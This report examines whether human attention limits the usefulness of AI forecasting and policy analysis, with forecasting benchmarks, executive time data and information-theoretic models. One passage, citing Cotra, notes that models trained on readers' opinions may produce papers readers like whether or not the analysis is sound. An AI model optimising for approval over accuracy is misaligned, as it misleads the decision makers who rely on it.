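# Human attention as the limit on the use of AI strategic analysis

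## From computing power to a decision: the steps and the question

Strategic analysis is the forecasting, scenario work, drafting of policy options and assessment of rivals done to inform a decision. Officials, intelligence services, consultants and company research staff have long supplied it, slowly and at some expense. AI systems can now do a growing part of this work in minutes, and can produce far more of it than any official, company board or electorate could read. It is much less clear how far the extra analysis improves decisions. A forecast has no effect until someone acts on it. Several steps lie between the computer that produces it and the person who acts, and only some of them go faster with more computing power.

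Suppose a minister has one week to decide whether to restrict an AI model that a company in her country is about to release. Her security agency suspects that the model could help criminals break into the computers of hospitals and power companies. The company's managers deny this, and an allied government wants to know what she intends to do. She could block the release, limit it to customers the agency has vetted, attach conditions, or leave it alone. She also has to get a budget through parliament that week, so suppose she can find about six hours for the question. Those six hours are her attention budget, meaning the careful thought she can give the matter in that time.

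### The steps in the minister's week

Somebody has to produce the analysis, check it and select what goes to the minister. She then has to absorb it and decide, and her officials have to carry out the decision. Computing power greatly speeds up production and does part of the checking and selecting. The rest has so far taken human hours.

AI systems produce output through inference, which means running a trained model. Inference uses computing power, or compute, and more compute gives either more output or output that the system has done more work on. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Two minutes in, the system had started three subsidiary agents and gone through 16 websites. After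 five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent with its reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that fifty years of vaccine work have failed.

The minister's staff could run hundreds of such questions at once. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a tournament held in autumn 2025. The prize-winning bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the other entrants, and the fifteen best spent around $1.40 per question. At that price a thousand forecasts cost $1,400, but the minister would need almost seventeen hours to spend one minute on each.

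Even in production, more chips do not speed up every step. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, discussed this in an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A hard theoretical problem may need three or four insights, each building on the one before, and a hundred AI systems working in parallel would still have to find them in order.

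The 2026 results put AI forecasters about level with the best human ones on questions that resolve within months. On September 5th an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article adds that the cup does not necessarily attract the world's best human forecasters. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in the field. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving machines are being compared with a human baseline that has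 not been updated. Metaculus avoids this problem by giving bots and its own professional forecasters the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935) and down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot. AI and human forecasters differ far more in price than in accuracy. By the Hindustan Times account, a superforecasters' forecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars.

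Governments have begun to buy AI forecasting. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector.

These scores do not show that the analysis the minister's staff have is reliable, so it needs checking. Tournament questions mostly ask whether something will happen. The minister wants to know what will happen if she restricts the model, and how that differs from what will happen if she does not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at plain ones. Experts consulted for the article thought that the systems had improved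 since but were still behind top superforecasters.

A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead. Governments may well restrict models mostly when trouble has already started, in which case attacks will be more frequent where restrictions exist, even if the restrictions caused none of them. To isolate the effect of the minister's choice, her staff would have to hold the other circumstances fixed. Ten circumstances that can each go two ways make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but would only somewhat increase the bill for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has yet published a study of how well it works. The minister's decision is also about AI, a subject on which both human and AI forecasters have done badly. In the summer of 2026 the best of them gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the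 Millennium Problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, within the year, and Alexander counts this among their failures.

AI systems use computing power to do a good deal of the checking. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a leading system in which several models make forecasts and another model reviews their reasoning before settling on a final figure. But this works best where there is a quick, objective test of success. Cotra contrasted code, which either runs or fails to run, with a policy paper, for which the closest thing to a test is whether a reader thinks it is good. Developers who train models on readers' opinions will get papers that readers like, whether or not the analysis is sound. So someone the minister trusts has to vouch for whatever no test can settle. Cotra said more generally that people slow the work down if they check everything AI systems do, but hand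 the systems power if they stop checking.

More findings pass the checks than can be considered in six hours, so the staff select from them. A model can rank a thousand findings in seconds, but someone must first state what to rank them by. This depends on how much the minister cares about the hospitals, the company's investors and the ally's goodwill, which she may not have worked out herself. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that a decision maker can do little with the bare probability of one outcome. She needs to understand why it is likely and what would make it less so, and to look over many alternatives. The forecaster is hopeful that AI systems will make probabilistic forecasts useful to people who never had a use for them, because the systems can answer a decision maker's detailed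 questions.

Absorbing analysis means reading or hearing it, understanding it, and letting it change the decision where it should. A clearer page saves a minister some minutes, but a faster chip does not make her read faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses a thought experiment to extend this problem to whole societies. If technology sped up tenfold and human thinking did not, people would be like a population that lived through the technical change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. On that scale, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier. According to the paper, superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but the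 speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions would probably still hold good decisions back.

Deciding overlaps with absorbing the analysis, but it also involves other people. The minister has to hear from the company, consult her lawyers, and perhaps persuade colleagues who have spent only ten minutes on the subject. Cotra gave the example of a treaty between the United States and China. AI systems might work out which terms would benefit both countries and how to enforce them, but people from both would probably still have to meet, discuss the agreement, and ratify something they felt good about. She thought this could become a bottleneck.

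AI can help with only part of carrying out the decision. It can draft the order and help monitor whether the company obeys it, but the company may go to court, and the court sets how long that takes. Cotra also expected AI systems to be better at proposing a plan than at running one for a year, just as they are better at writing code than policy, because developers can tell quickly whether an idea looks good but only slowly whether a long project went well. She thought petty rules make it harder for governments than for industry to adopt AI at all.

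### Fast takeoff and the contest for chips

Ministers with a week to spare could manage as they always have, so the case for worrying about their attention rests on the possibility of a fast takeoff, a period of months to a few years in which AI goes from speeding up AI research to far exceeding human ability. Cotra had in mind roughly twelve months from the automation of AI research to vastly superhuman AI, and said that she would much rather stretch this out to ten or twenty years. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, each improvement could speed up the next, and a decade or more of ordinary progress might take only a year or two. Ministers would then have to deal with new weapons, disputes and half-understood models at the same faster pace.

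The supply of analysis would grow as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the stock of chips available for inference grows very roughly 2.5 times a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together these trends would let the number of AI workers running at once grow about 25 times a year, or 625 times in two years, while the minister would still have six hours.

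Analysis would not necessarily be practically free, because the same chips could run further AI research, AI safety research, work on defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, commercial products, or analysis for governments and the public. Cotra expected that by default almost all AI labour would go into making AI better, because a company that diverted much of it alone would lose ground to its rivals. She guessed that a developer with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people might put 100 of them on safety. The leading company could keep its best model to itself, or the price to outside buyers could rise to match what the chips would earn in AI research. She thought outside buyers would probably have access at the start of a fast takeoff, while the leading companies are within about a month of one another, but was very uncertain about later access. Anyone who wants compute for analysis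 during the takeoff therefore has to be able to explain why that use deserves it.

Cotra proposed that funders prepare to buy computing power. She said more than 80 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grant money was then paying human salaries, for work such as research, policy analysis and advocacy. In a few years AI systems might be better than most of the people it funds, and most of the money should then go to AI model credits or rented chips for a similar range of work. That could mean having billions of dollars ready and spending them very quickly. In the meantime, she wanted the organisation to keep testing which of its grantees' work AI could do and to track inference as a share of its giving. To guard against a jump in prices, it could hold shares in chip makers, or own chips and rent them out when it needed them less.

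Cotra acknowledged two difficulties with the proposal. The first is the funder's own procedure, in which a junior employee persuades a manager, who persuades someone higher up, through as many as four layers. Nobody would want to approve a billion dollars that way, and Cotra did not claim to know what should replace it. Second, she doubted that AI would be good by default at policy design, negotiation or moral philosophy, because companies train hardest for coding and AI research, though she thought systems good at AI research could help fill the gaps. The following year's forecasting results reduce that doubt somewhat for one kind of analysis, but they do little to answer the minister's question of what her own restriction would cause.

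### The attention claim

One claim about AI strategic analysis is that, during a fast takeoff, what it achieves depends on how much of it officials, boards and the public can absorb, and not on how much compute is available to produce it. Once good analysis takes up all the attention they can give it, using more compute to produce more soon adds little. The claim has no single canonical statement, though it owes much to the economist Herbert Simon's account of how plentiful information makes attention scarce. Cotra worried about the quality of AI's policy work, the price of chips and the slowness of meetings, but did not argue that readers would run out of hours for good analysis.

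People who reject the claim can reply that AI can condense the analysis to fit the hours available, that decision-makers can delegate the reading and judging to intermediaries they trust, and that only a few decisions matter enough to need much attention.

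## The case that attention is the limit

Readers were short of time long before AI could write for them. Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) argues that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared information to rabbits, which eat lettuce. A world with plenty of rabbits is short of lettuce, and somebody has to share out what there is. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints the passage at length.

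Simon also described a case close to the minister's. A foreign office decided it had a communications crisis because the teletypes that printed incoming dispatches fell behind whenever there was a lot of news from abroad. It replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Simon wrote that apparently no one asked whether the foreign minister and the officials who read the dispatches could cope with the larger volume. Caulfield (2018) quotes the story in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*. It is an anecdote and does not establish that the minister's decisions got no better. But a government that responds to a crisis by buying more inference, without changing who reads the output, is also adding material to read without adding capacity to read it.

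Simon rejected the principle of "the more information the better", but he thought a machine could spare an organisation's attention if it took in more information than it passed on. The reply about condensing starts from this idea.

### What a page costs its reader

Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. He suggested that his friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The result usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

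AI makes this imbalance far larger. Suppose an official spends five hours a week reading analysis at 238 words a minute, an assumed pace for ordinary prose. That comes to about 71,000 words a week, the length of a short book. In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* put the price of running a model better than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model of late 2022, at around four cents per million tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that price, generating the official's weekly reading would cost less than a cent. The strongest models cost far more, and a careful forecast involves many drafts that nobody reads. But even at a thousand times the price, the week's reading would cost about four dollars to produce and would still take the official five hours to read.

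Reading is also only part of paying attention. Karl Deutsch, a Harvard professor of government who commented on Simon's talk, described attention as a series of operations. By Caulfield's account, these include noticing roughly what deserves a look, keeping track of it, working out what it resembles, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. The minister has to fit several of these into her six hours. If she reads for two of those hours, she finishes fewer than 29,000 words.

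### The hours that readers have

The best-known records of how powerful people spend their time come from a 2018 study of chief executives by Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School. Assistants to 27 heads of large companies, with average revenue of $13.1 billion, logged the executives' time in 15-minute blocks for three months (Fortune, 2018). The executives worked 62.5 hours a week (Citizen Digital, *How successful CEOs manage their time*). They had 37 meetings a week, which took up 72 per cent of their working time, and most of their stretches of time alone lasted an hour or less (Associations Now, 2018).

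That leaves about seventeen and a half hours a week outside meetings, most of it in short pieces. Five hours of reading analysis would take more than a quarter of that time, before any email or urgent calls. According to a second report by Fortune (2018), the executives spent about 36 per cent of their time reacting to events and 43 per cent on the agenda they had set. Reacting therefore took more than twenty hours a week, and would presumably take more in a crisis.

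Chief executives also absorb analysis in meetings, by hearing briefings and asking questions about them. Porter and Nohria said that executives need time with each group partly to gather the information that good decisions require. Executives can therefore absorb somewhat more than their reading hours suggest, but there is still a limit. An executive who did nothing but read for the whole 62.5 hours would finish about 890,000 words, and more computing power would not raise that figure. Twenty-seven company heads are also a small group from which to infer anything about ministers, who may have more or less time for analysis.

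Company boards give better evidence, because directors receive their reading in a pack whose pages can be counted. Law Debenture, a British professional-services firm, reports on a survey of 1,857 people at 1,676 organisations. In it, the average board pack was 220 pages long in 2025, 27 per cent longer than in 2019, and boards met 34 per cent more often. If both averages hold for the same boards, a director received about 70 per cent more pages in 2025 than in 2019.

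Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* says that a director reads at most 30 pages of such material an hour and spends three to four hours on each pack. At that rate the average pack takes more than seven hours, so a typical director reads about half of it. The rate agrees with 238 words a minute if a page holds some 480 words. Board Intelligence sells services for improving board papers, so it has an interest in the problem, and its figures and Law Debenture's may not describe the same directors. But other sources also suggest that directors have too much to read. *Information overload*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, says that packs in financial services often exceed a thousand pages without the annual report, and that board members have been just about managing and may have no room for unexpected events. John Manzoni, who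 chairs the energy company SSE and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, complained to Board Intelligence of receiving 1,200 pages to read over a weekend, which would take forty hours at 30 pages an hour.

People wrote nearly all of these board packs. *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (Governance Intelligence, June 2026) reported that only 10 per cent of the organisations surveyed used AI tools to prepare or distribute board materials or to document meetings, while directors at half of them had said in the past two years that the materials were too long. Packs grew even though writing them was expensive. The organisations in Law Debenture's survey spent an average of £2.8 million a year on board reporting. Company secretaries are trying to cut the packs, but without that effort packs seem unlikely to get shorter once another fifty pages cost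 almost nothing.

Not all the board evidence supports the attention claim. Law Debenture's respondents rated more board packs poor or weak than good, and 57 per cent of directors told Board Intelligence in 2024 that finding the key messages in their papers was like looking for a needle in a haystack. Perhaps those directors have enough time but bad papers. If so, better analysis in fewer pages might help them a great deal, and some of the computing power spent on it would be worthwhile.

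Bank regulators have tried to protect directors' attention. After a multi-year review of how boards at the largest banks worked, the Federal Reserve warned in its *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017) that directors who do not actively manage the flow of information can be "overwhelmed by the quantity and complexity of information they receive". The Federal Reserve had added to the problem itself, and it identified 27 of its own supervisory letters, containing more than 170 expectations of boards, that it might revise or withdraw. It also proposed to send most of its formal findings of problems to senior managers instead of directors, so that directors could concentrate on strategy, risk and holding the managers to account. The final version applies to institutions with more than $100 billion in assets, and RegAlert's summary, *SR 21-3*, lists directing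 information flows among five marks of an effective board.

The proposal also offers some support for the other side. Directors depend on managers for the quality and availability of what they read, which the Federal Reserve called an inherent disadvantage. Directors who could commission an independent AI assessment of the managers' plans would learn things they could not learn by spending more time on the managers' own papers.

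Voters together have much more spare time than ministers or directors, but little reason to spend it on policy. Anthony Downs gave the classic explanation in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). One vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen who spends an evening studying the parties' AI policies gives up that time and gains almost nothing from voting better. Economists call the result rational ignorance. The theory does not account for the many people who follow politics closely out of enjoyment or duty, but it explains why most people do not study policy papers.

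The theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims began to develop in 2003, lets one calculate when a person will stop paying attention altogether. It assumes that people can get almost any information but cannot process it all, so they choose what to attend to. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, work through the case of a manager who sets a price without being sure of market conditions. The manager's level of attention, from 0 for none to 1 for full, is

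1 − λ / (2ra²σ²), or zero if that is negative.

Here λ is the effort of processing a unit of information, r is how much the manager loses from a mistake, a is how far the right price moves when conditions change, and σ² is how uncertain the conditions are. With a and σ² set to 1, attention is 0.9 when r is five times λ, 0.5 when r equals λ, and zero when r is half of λ or less. Downs's voter is in the zero range, because r for a voter is only their own stake in getting the vote right.

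The formula has no term for the cost of producing information, so the voter's attention stays at zero even if analysis becomes a thousand times cheaper to write. AI could change the outcome by lowering λ, for instance by answering a citizen's questions in plain words, but that would help people absorb analysis rather than supply more of it. Martin Shubik, a Yale economist who also commented on Simon's talk, thought that extra supply could do harm. He said that an average shareholder who receives full accounts with footnotes he does not understand is easy to swindle.

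### A model with two limits

The benefit of more analysis to a reader with little time depends on how good the analysis already is. A small model, invented for this report, illustrates this trade-off. Its mathematics comes from the manager's case in Maćkowiak and colleagues, where the unknown quantity follows a normal distribution.

The minister needs to know a quantity, such as how much damage the AI model will do if she lets the company release it. Before any analysis, her uncertainty about it has variance 1. Her staff's analysis gives an estimate whose error has variance 1/c, where c is the precision of the analysis and rises with the computing power they use. Someone who took in the whole analysis would reduce the variance to 1/(1+c), removing a share c/(1+c) of the original uncertainty.

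The minister does not take in the whole of it. Suppose she absorbs κ nats, a nat being a unit of information like the bit but about 1.44 times as large. For a normally distributed quantity, κ nats reduce the variance to e^(−2κ) of what it was, so she picks up a share 1 − e^(−2κ) of what the analysis had to offer. Multiplying the two gives the share of her uncertainty that disappears:

[c/(1+c)] × (1 − e^(−2κ))

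If the harm from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error, as it does for the manager, she avoids the same share of the avoidable harm.

| Precision of the analysis (c) | Reader absorbs 0.1 nats | 0.5 nats | 1 nat | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.316 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.575 | 0.786 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.179 | 0.626 | 0.856 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 0.631 | 0.864 | 0.999 |

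If a reader absorbs half a nat of information from analysis of precision 10, her uncertainty falls by 57.5%. Analysis ten times as precise would reduce it by 62.6%, and even perfect analysis would reduce it by only 63.2%, because her attention limits how much she can learn. If she instead absorbed twice as much information from the original analysis, her uncertainty would fall by 78.6%.

The result reverses when the analysis is poor. At precision 1, a tenfold increase in precision takes the same reader from 0.316 to 0.575, while doubling her attention takes her only to 0.432. The two gains are equal at a precision of about 2.3, where a reader who took in everything would lose 70 per cent of her uncertainty. Below that, the increase in precision helps her more. So the claim that attention is the limit holds only for questions that AI systems already answer well. The minister's main question,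 what her own restriction would cause, may well be one they answer badly, because it calls for a conditional forecast.

Falling returns alone do not show that attention is the cause. In the last column, where the reader takes in everything, raising precision from 1 to 10 adds 0.409, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 0.081. The proportional gains are the same in every column because the two limits multiply. A researcher who found that ten times more computing power barely improved a ministry's decisions could not conclude from this that the ministers were too busy. To test that, the researcher would have to give some of the ministers more time with the same analysis and see whether their decisions improved.

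The model overstates what computing power can do, because it lets precision rise without limit, as if every extra run of an AI system brought independent evidence. Runs of one system tend to share its mistakes. A thousand more forecasts from the systems that put a solved Millennium Problem at 5 per cent in the summer of 2026 would probably have clustered around a similar figure. In that case precision stops rising well before attention runs out, and neither more chips nor more reading would help the minister much. The model also assumes that she knows how precise the analysis is. If she trusts poor analysis too much, reading it closely could leave her worse off.

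The claim that attention is the limit holds only if κ is small, and nobody has measured κ for a minister. Absorbing three nats would remove 99.8 per cent of the uncertainty that the analysis could remove, so her attention would hardly matter. One may object that three nats is very little, since a minister can read "7 per cent" in a second. The answer has to be that κ measures what she understands and believes well enough to act on. A bare number from a source she cannot question does not change her view much, and she may be right not to let it. How much of a long analysis a short summary can convey is disputed in the reply about condensing.

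Maćkowiak and colleagues give another reason to doubt that scarce attention does much damage. In one of their examples, an employer who can learn only so much about an applicant decides whether to hire them. The employer designs the inquiry to rarely miss a superb candidate or hire a terrible one. Most of the mistakes involve candidates who were barely worth hiring or barely not, so they do little harm. A minister who allocated her attention as well as this employer would get the large questions right and make her errors on the small ones.

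But the paper acknowledges that its theory fits repeated decisions better than new, quick, one-off ones. A personnel manager reading the hundredth CV of the day has learned from experience what to look at, whereas a driver is unlikely to pick out exactly the most useful facts in time when a car ahead bursts a tyre and spins out of control. The minister has never restricted an AI model before. The theory assumes that she spends her κ on the right parts of the analysis, so it probably overestimates how well she uses her attention.

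The theory also predicts that people short of attention will consider only a few of the options open to them. This would limit one of the more attractive uses of AI analysis, proposing policies that nobody in the ministry had thought of. If the minister can weigh only four options, a list of four hundred helps only if somebody chooses the right four for the minister to consider.

Even where the ceiling is close, more computing power may be worth buying. Beyond precision 10, a reader who absorbs half a nat can gain at most 0.057 more. But if a wrong decision could cost billions of dollars, avoiding a twentieth of that loss would justify a very large inference bill. The case against spending more on analysis therefore holds only if chips are expensive and attention is scarce. Both could happen in a fast takeoff, when AI companies would want the same chips for research.

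### Ten times the decisions

A minister who runs short of time can ordinarily put a question off until next month. Simon's father had a similar rule, never to sign anything in front of a salesman. Simon thought such rules useful because a listener often notices the flaw in a fast talker's argument only the next day. Deutsch was also inclined to delay action while the information was inconclusive. A fast AI takeoff may not allow time for such delays.

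*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical century in which events happen ten times as fast. Thirty newly independent states would have written their constitutions within a year. President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba, and Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. The paper predicts a similar acceleration from AI, in which decisions about new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space would arrive close together, and many would be hard to reverse.

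In the model, suppose the minister used to absorb one nat on each important decision, from analysis of precision 10, which removed a 0.79 share of her uncertainty about it. Now ten such decisions reach her in the time one used to take. If she divides the same hours evenly, she absorbs a tenth of a nat on each, and the share falls to 0.16. Her staff respond by using a hundred times as much computing power to raise the precision to 1,000, but the share rises only to 0.18.

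The pressure also makes attention the limit for weaker analysis. When the minister absorbed a full nat, ten times the precision helped her more than twice the attention until the analysis was good enough to remove 87 per cent of the uncertainty of a reader who absorbed all of it. When she absorbs only a tenth of a nat, that threshold falls to about 50 per cent. An adviser who was right to spend money on better forecasts before the takeoff might therefore be wrong to continue during it, even if the forecasts were still mediocre.

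These figures assume that a tenfold acceleration in technology brings ten times as many decisions to the same person, which is probably too simple. The paper predicts uneven progress, faster in mathematics and computer science and slower where research depends on expensive or slow experiments. Some new technologies will need no minister's approval. Governments can also appoint more ministers or hand decisions to officials, and a minister can spend less time on decisions that hardly matter. But the new decisions would be less familiar than the old ones, and Deutsch's last operation, learning from the result, would often come too late to help with the next decision.

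A minister can also do some of her reading before the takeoff begins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends improving people's understanding of an intelligence explosion now, so that they need less time to catch up when they have to decide. In the model, a minister who absorbs a full nat from analysis of precision 1 in a quiet month removes 43% of her uncertainty. If she waits and absorbs a tenth of a nat during the takeoff, even analysis a thousand times as precise removes only 18%. But early reading helps only with questions that somebody saw coming, and some of it will be out of date by the time she has to decide.

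## The reply that AI can condense the analysis

Someone who thinks that condensing solves the problem can accept all the figures on reading speeds and board packs. Those figures are a reason not to use computing power to write more for the minister to read. But her staff can also use it to improve a page of fixed length, by having AI systems read more sources, rerun forecasts, check the reasoning and cut what she does not need. With more computation, she learns more from the same two minutes of reading.

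Simon wanted something like this from the computers of 1971. In a passage reprinted by Conversable Economist, he wrote that a management information system should rearrange the information that reaches a manager so that he spends less time receiving it, rather than aim to bring him all the information he needs.

### Simon's test

Simon held that a new computer or office reduces the demand on everyone else's attention "only if it absorbs more information previously received by others than it produces". *Information and Attention*, a blog post with extracts from his chapter, gives two ways he thought a system could do this. It can receive and store information that people would otherwise have to receive, or it can turn information into something that takes fewer hours to read. He thought designers usually began by asking what information a system would supply, when they should ask how much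 it would let them withhold.

The phrase "previously received by others" is easy to overlook. An AI system that reads ten thousand web pages to write a report saves nobody any time if nobody in the ministry was going to read those pages.

Suppose that without AI the minister would get 40 pages from her agency, the company and the ally about the model's release. At 30 pages an hour, she would need 80 minutes to read them. Her staff could give her one of three AI products instead.

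A 60-page AI report takes two hours to read. Even if she trusts it enough to read nothing else, she loses 40 minutes, so the report fails the test.

The staff could have an AI system write a thousand such reports, 60,000 pages in all, and condense them into a one-page brief. Because the staff ordered those reports only to produce the brief, condensing them doesn't in itself save the reader any time. By Simon's test, the brief saves her attention only if she stops reading the 40-page folder. If she does, she saves 78 minutes. If she reads both for fear that the brief left something out, she spends two minutes more than before. The thousand reports may still be worth producing because they make the brief more accurate, but that is a separate benefit from saving her attention.

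An assistant that answers questions stores the whole file and produces text only when a leader asks for it. She can read ten 100-word answers in about four minutes, but she could also spend an evening asking questions and use more time than the briefing folder would have taken. Simon's test concerns the attention of the whole organisation, so whether the assistant passes depends on how she uses it and on whether it also saves her officials the work of looking things up.

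### Putting more computation into one page

One method is to write the page in layers, so that a reader who doubts a statement can open it and see the analysis behind it. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* that AI forecasters usually discuss the evidence in prose and then attach a probability, so a reader can't tell how one led to the other. Their system starts from a base probability, calculated where possible with a standard statistical model. It then lists the circumstances the model leaves out, gives each a number by which to multiply the odds, and calculates the result.

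Suppose the base probability that the release leads to a serious attack on hospitals is 2 per cent, or odds of 0.0204. A known weakness in hospital software doubles the odds, and the company's monitoring of its customers multiplies them by 0.6. This gives odds of 0.0245, or a probability of 2.4 per cent. The minister reads that figure and the two circumstances. An adviser who doubts the doubling can open that step to see the evidence, and an official can go down to the data behind the 2 per cent. None of them has to read a layer whose result they accept.

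The layered structure also improved the forecasts. Researchers usually score forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the layered system scored 0.1225, compared with 0.1342 for the same AI model answering in prose. Because each adjustment was on record, Cao and colleagues could have another model check them against events afterwards. On questions about share prices, 73 per cent of the adjustments went in the right direction, and the system overstated effects more often than it understated them. The system also left out things it had found. A ceasefire involving Iran drove a market rally in April 2026, but only about half of the forecasts for that day included it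 as a factor, though the search notes often mentioned it. A reader who opened the layers would see what the system used, but would be less likely to notice what it had left out.

A second method is to run many forecasts and report only their average. The accuracy of any single run depends partly on luck, because the system may miss an article or settle on a poor precedent. Suppose two runs give 10 and 30 per cent and the event does not happen. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, while the squared error of their mean, 20 per cent, is 0.04. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. This holds for any number of forecasts and either outcome, so averaging helps more when the runs disagree more.

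The page can also give the spread, for instance that nine in ten runs fell between 2 and 3 per cent. But a narrow spread among runs of one system shows the minister only that the system is consistent, and all the runs may still be wrong.

A third method is to leave out whatever could not change the decision. Suppose that blocking the release would cost $40 million, and that an attack, which blocking would prevent, would do $1 billion of damage. Blocking is then worth it if the probability of an attack exceeds 4 per cent. If the forecasts all lie between 2 and 3 per cent, the experts' disagreement over which is right does not affect her choice and can stay off the page. The page should include anything that could raise the probability above 4 per cent, such as a second weakness that her agency has not finished investigating.

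She can then ask the assistant about what the page does not cover. In six minutes she can read the page and eight or nine short answers, not counting the time it takes to ask the questions. She can skip what she already knows, which the writer of a general briefing cannot do for her.

In the model with two limits, all these methods raise κ, the information the minister absorbs, without taking more of her time. When ten decisions arrived at once, she absorbed 0.1 nats on each, and analysis of precision 10 removed 0.165 of her uncertainty. If better pages let her absorb 0.5 nats on each in the same time, that share would rise to 0.575, recovering about two thirds of what she lost when the ten decisions arrived. Making the analysis far more precise barely changed the share.

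Condensing the analysis would help even if the summary lost much of its precision. At 0.5 nats, the precision would have to fall from 10 to about 0.35 before she was back at 0.165. This assumes she knows how much the summary has lost, and she may not. The fivefold rise in κ is also an assumption, because nobody has measured how much more a minister learns per minute from a layered page than from an ordinary briefing.

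### Where more inference stops helping

Condensing the analysis to a page justifies a large use of computing power only if the page keeps improving as its producers use more. Forecasting gives the clearest evidence, because a forecast is a single number however much work goes into it, and it can be checked against what happens.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a system built at a research lab of the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the error fell sharply as the number of forecasts rose from one to five, but only modestly from five to fifteen. On another set of questions, a single forecast had an error score of 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140, so ten times the computation reduced the error by about 3.6 per cent.

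The method of combining the ten forecasts also made a difference. A model that read all ten and gave its own verdict scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average's 0.1140, because it gave too much weight to the outliers. A supervising model that listed the disagreements, searched for facts to settle them and overrode the average only when it was highly confident scored 0.1125. AI forecasters also tend to hedge towards 50 per cent. Correcting for this with a fixed formula that pushes the average away from the middle, turning 70 per cent into 81, took almost no extra work and improved the plain average's score to 0.1076, a larger gain than the nine extra forecasts had produced.

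Forecasts can also contradict each other. A system that takes questions one at a time might give the minister 3 per cent for an attack on at least one hospital and 4 per cent for an attack on at least three. These cannot both be right, and she would spend part of her six hours wondering which to believe. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a system answer a group of related questions and trained a small model to reconcile the answers. This reduced the Brier score by 9.3 per cent and most kinds of contradiction by 82 to 90 per cent, while averaging ten runs of the original question reduced the score by 6.6 per cent. When the small model was given the probabilities without the reasoning behind them, the reduction in the Brier score shrank to 2.7 per cent. A system that condenses forecasts well apparently needs the reasoning as well as the probabilities.

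The gains from repetition run out because the forecasts share mistakes. A theorem in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the error that remains when infinitely many models vote on a yes-or-no question and someone combines their votes in the best possible way:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ )

Here α is the accuracy of each model, ρ is how strongly any two models' errors are correlated, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.5, infinitely many of them combined will still be wrong 11.7 per cent of the time. If ρ is 0.8, they will be wrong 17.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 20 per cent for a single model.

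A buyer can get further by choosing models that make different mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic had five models answer 113 questions and tried all 101 permitted ways of allocating five forecasts among them. The best team used four different models. Dropping Grok 4, which ranked only third on its own, lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight, while dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The sample is small, and the researchers are more confident in the ranking than in the sizes of the differences.

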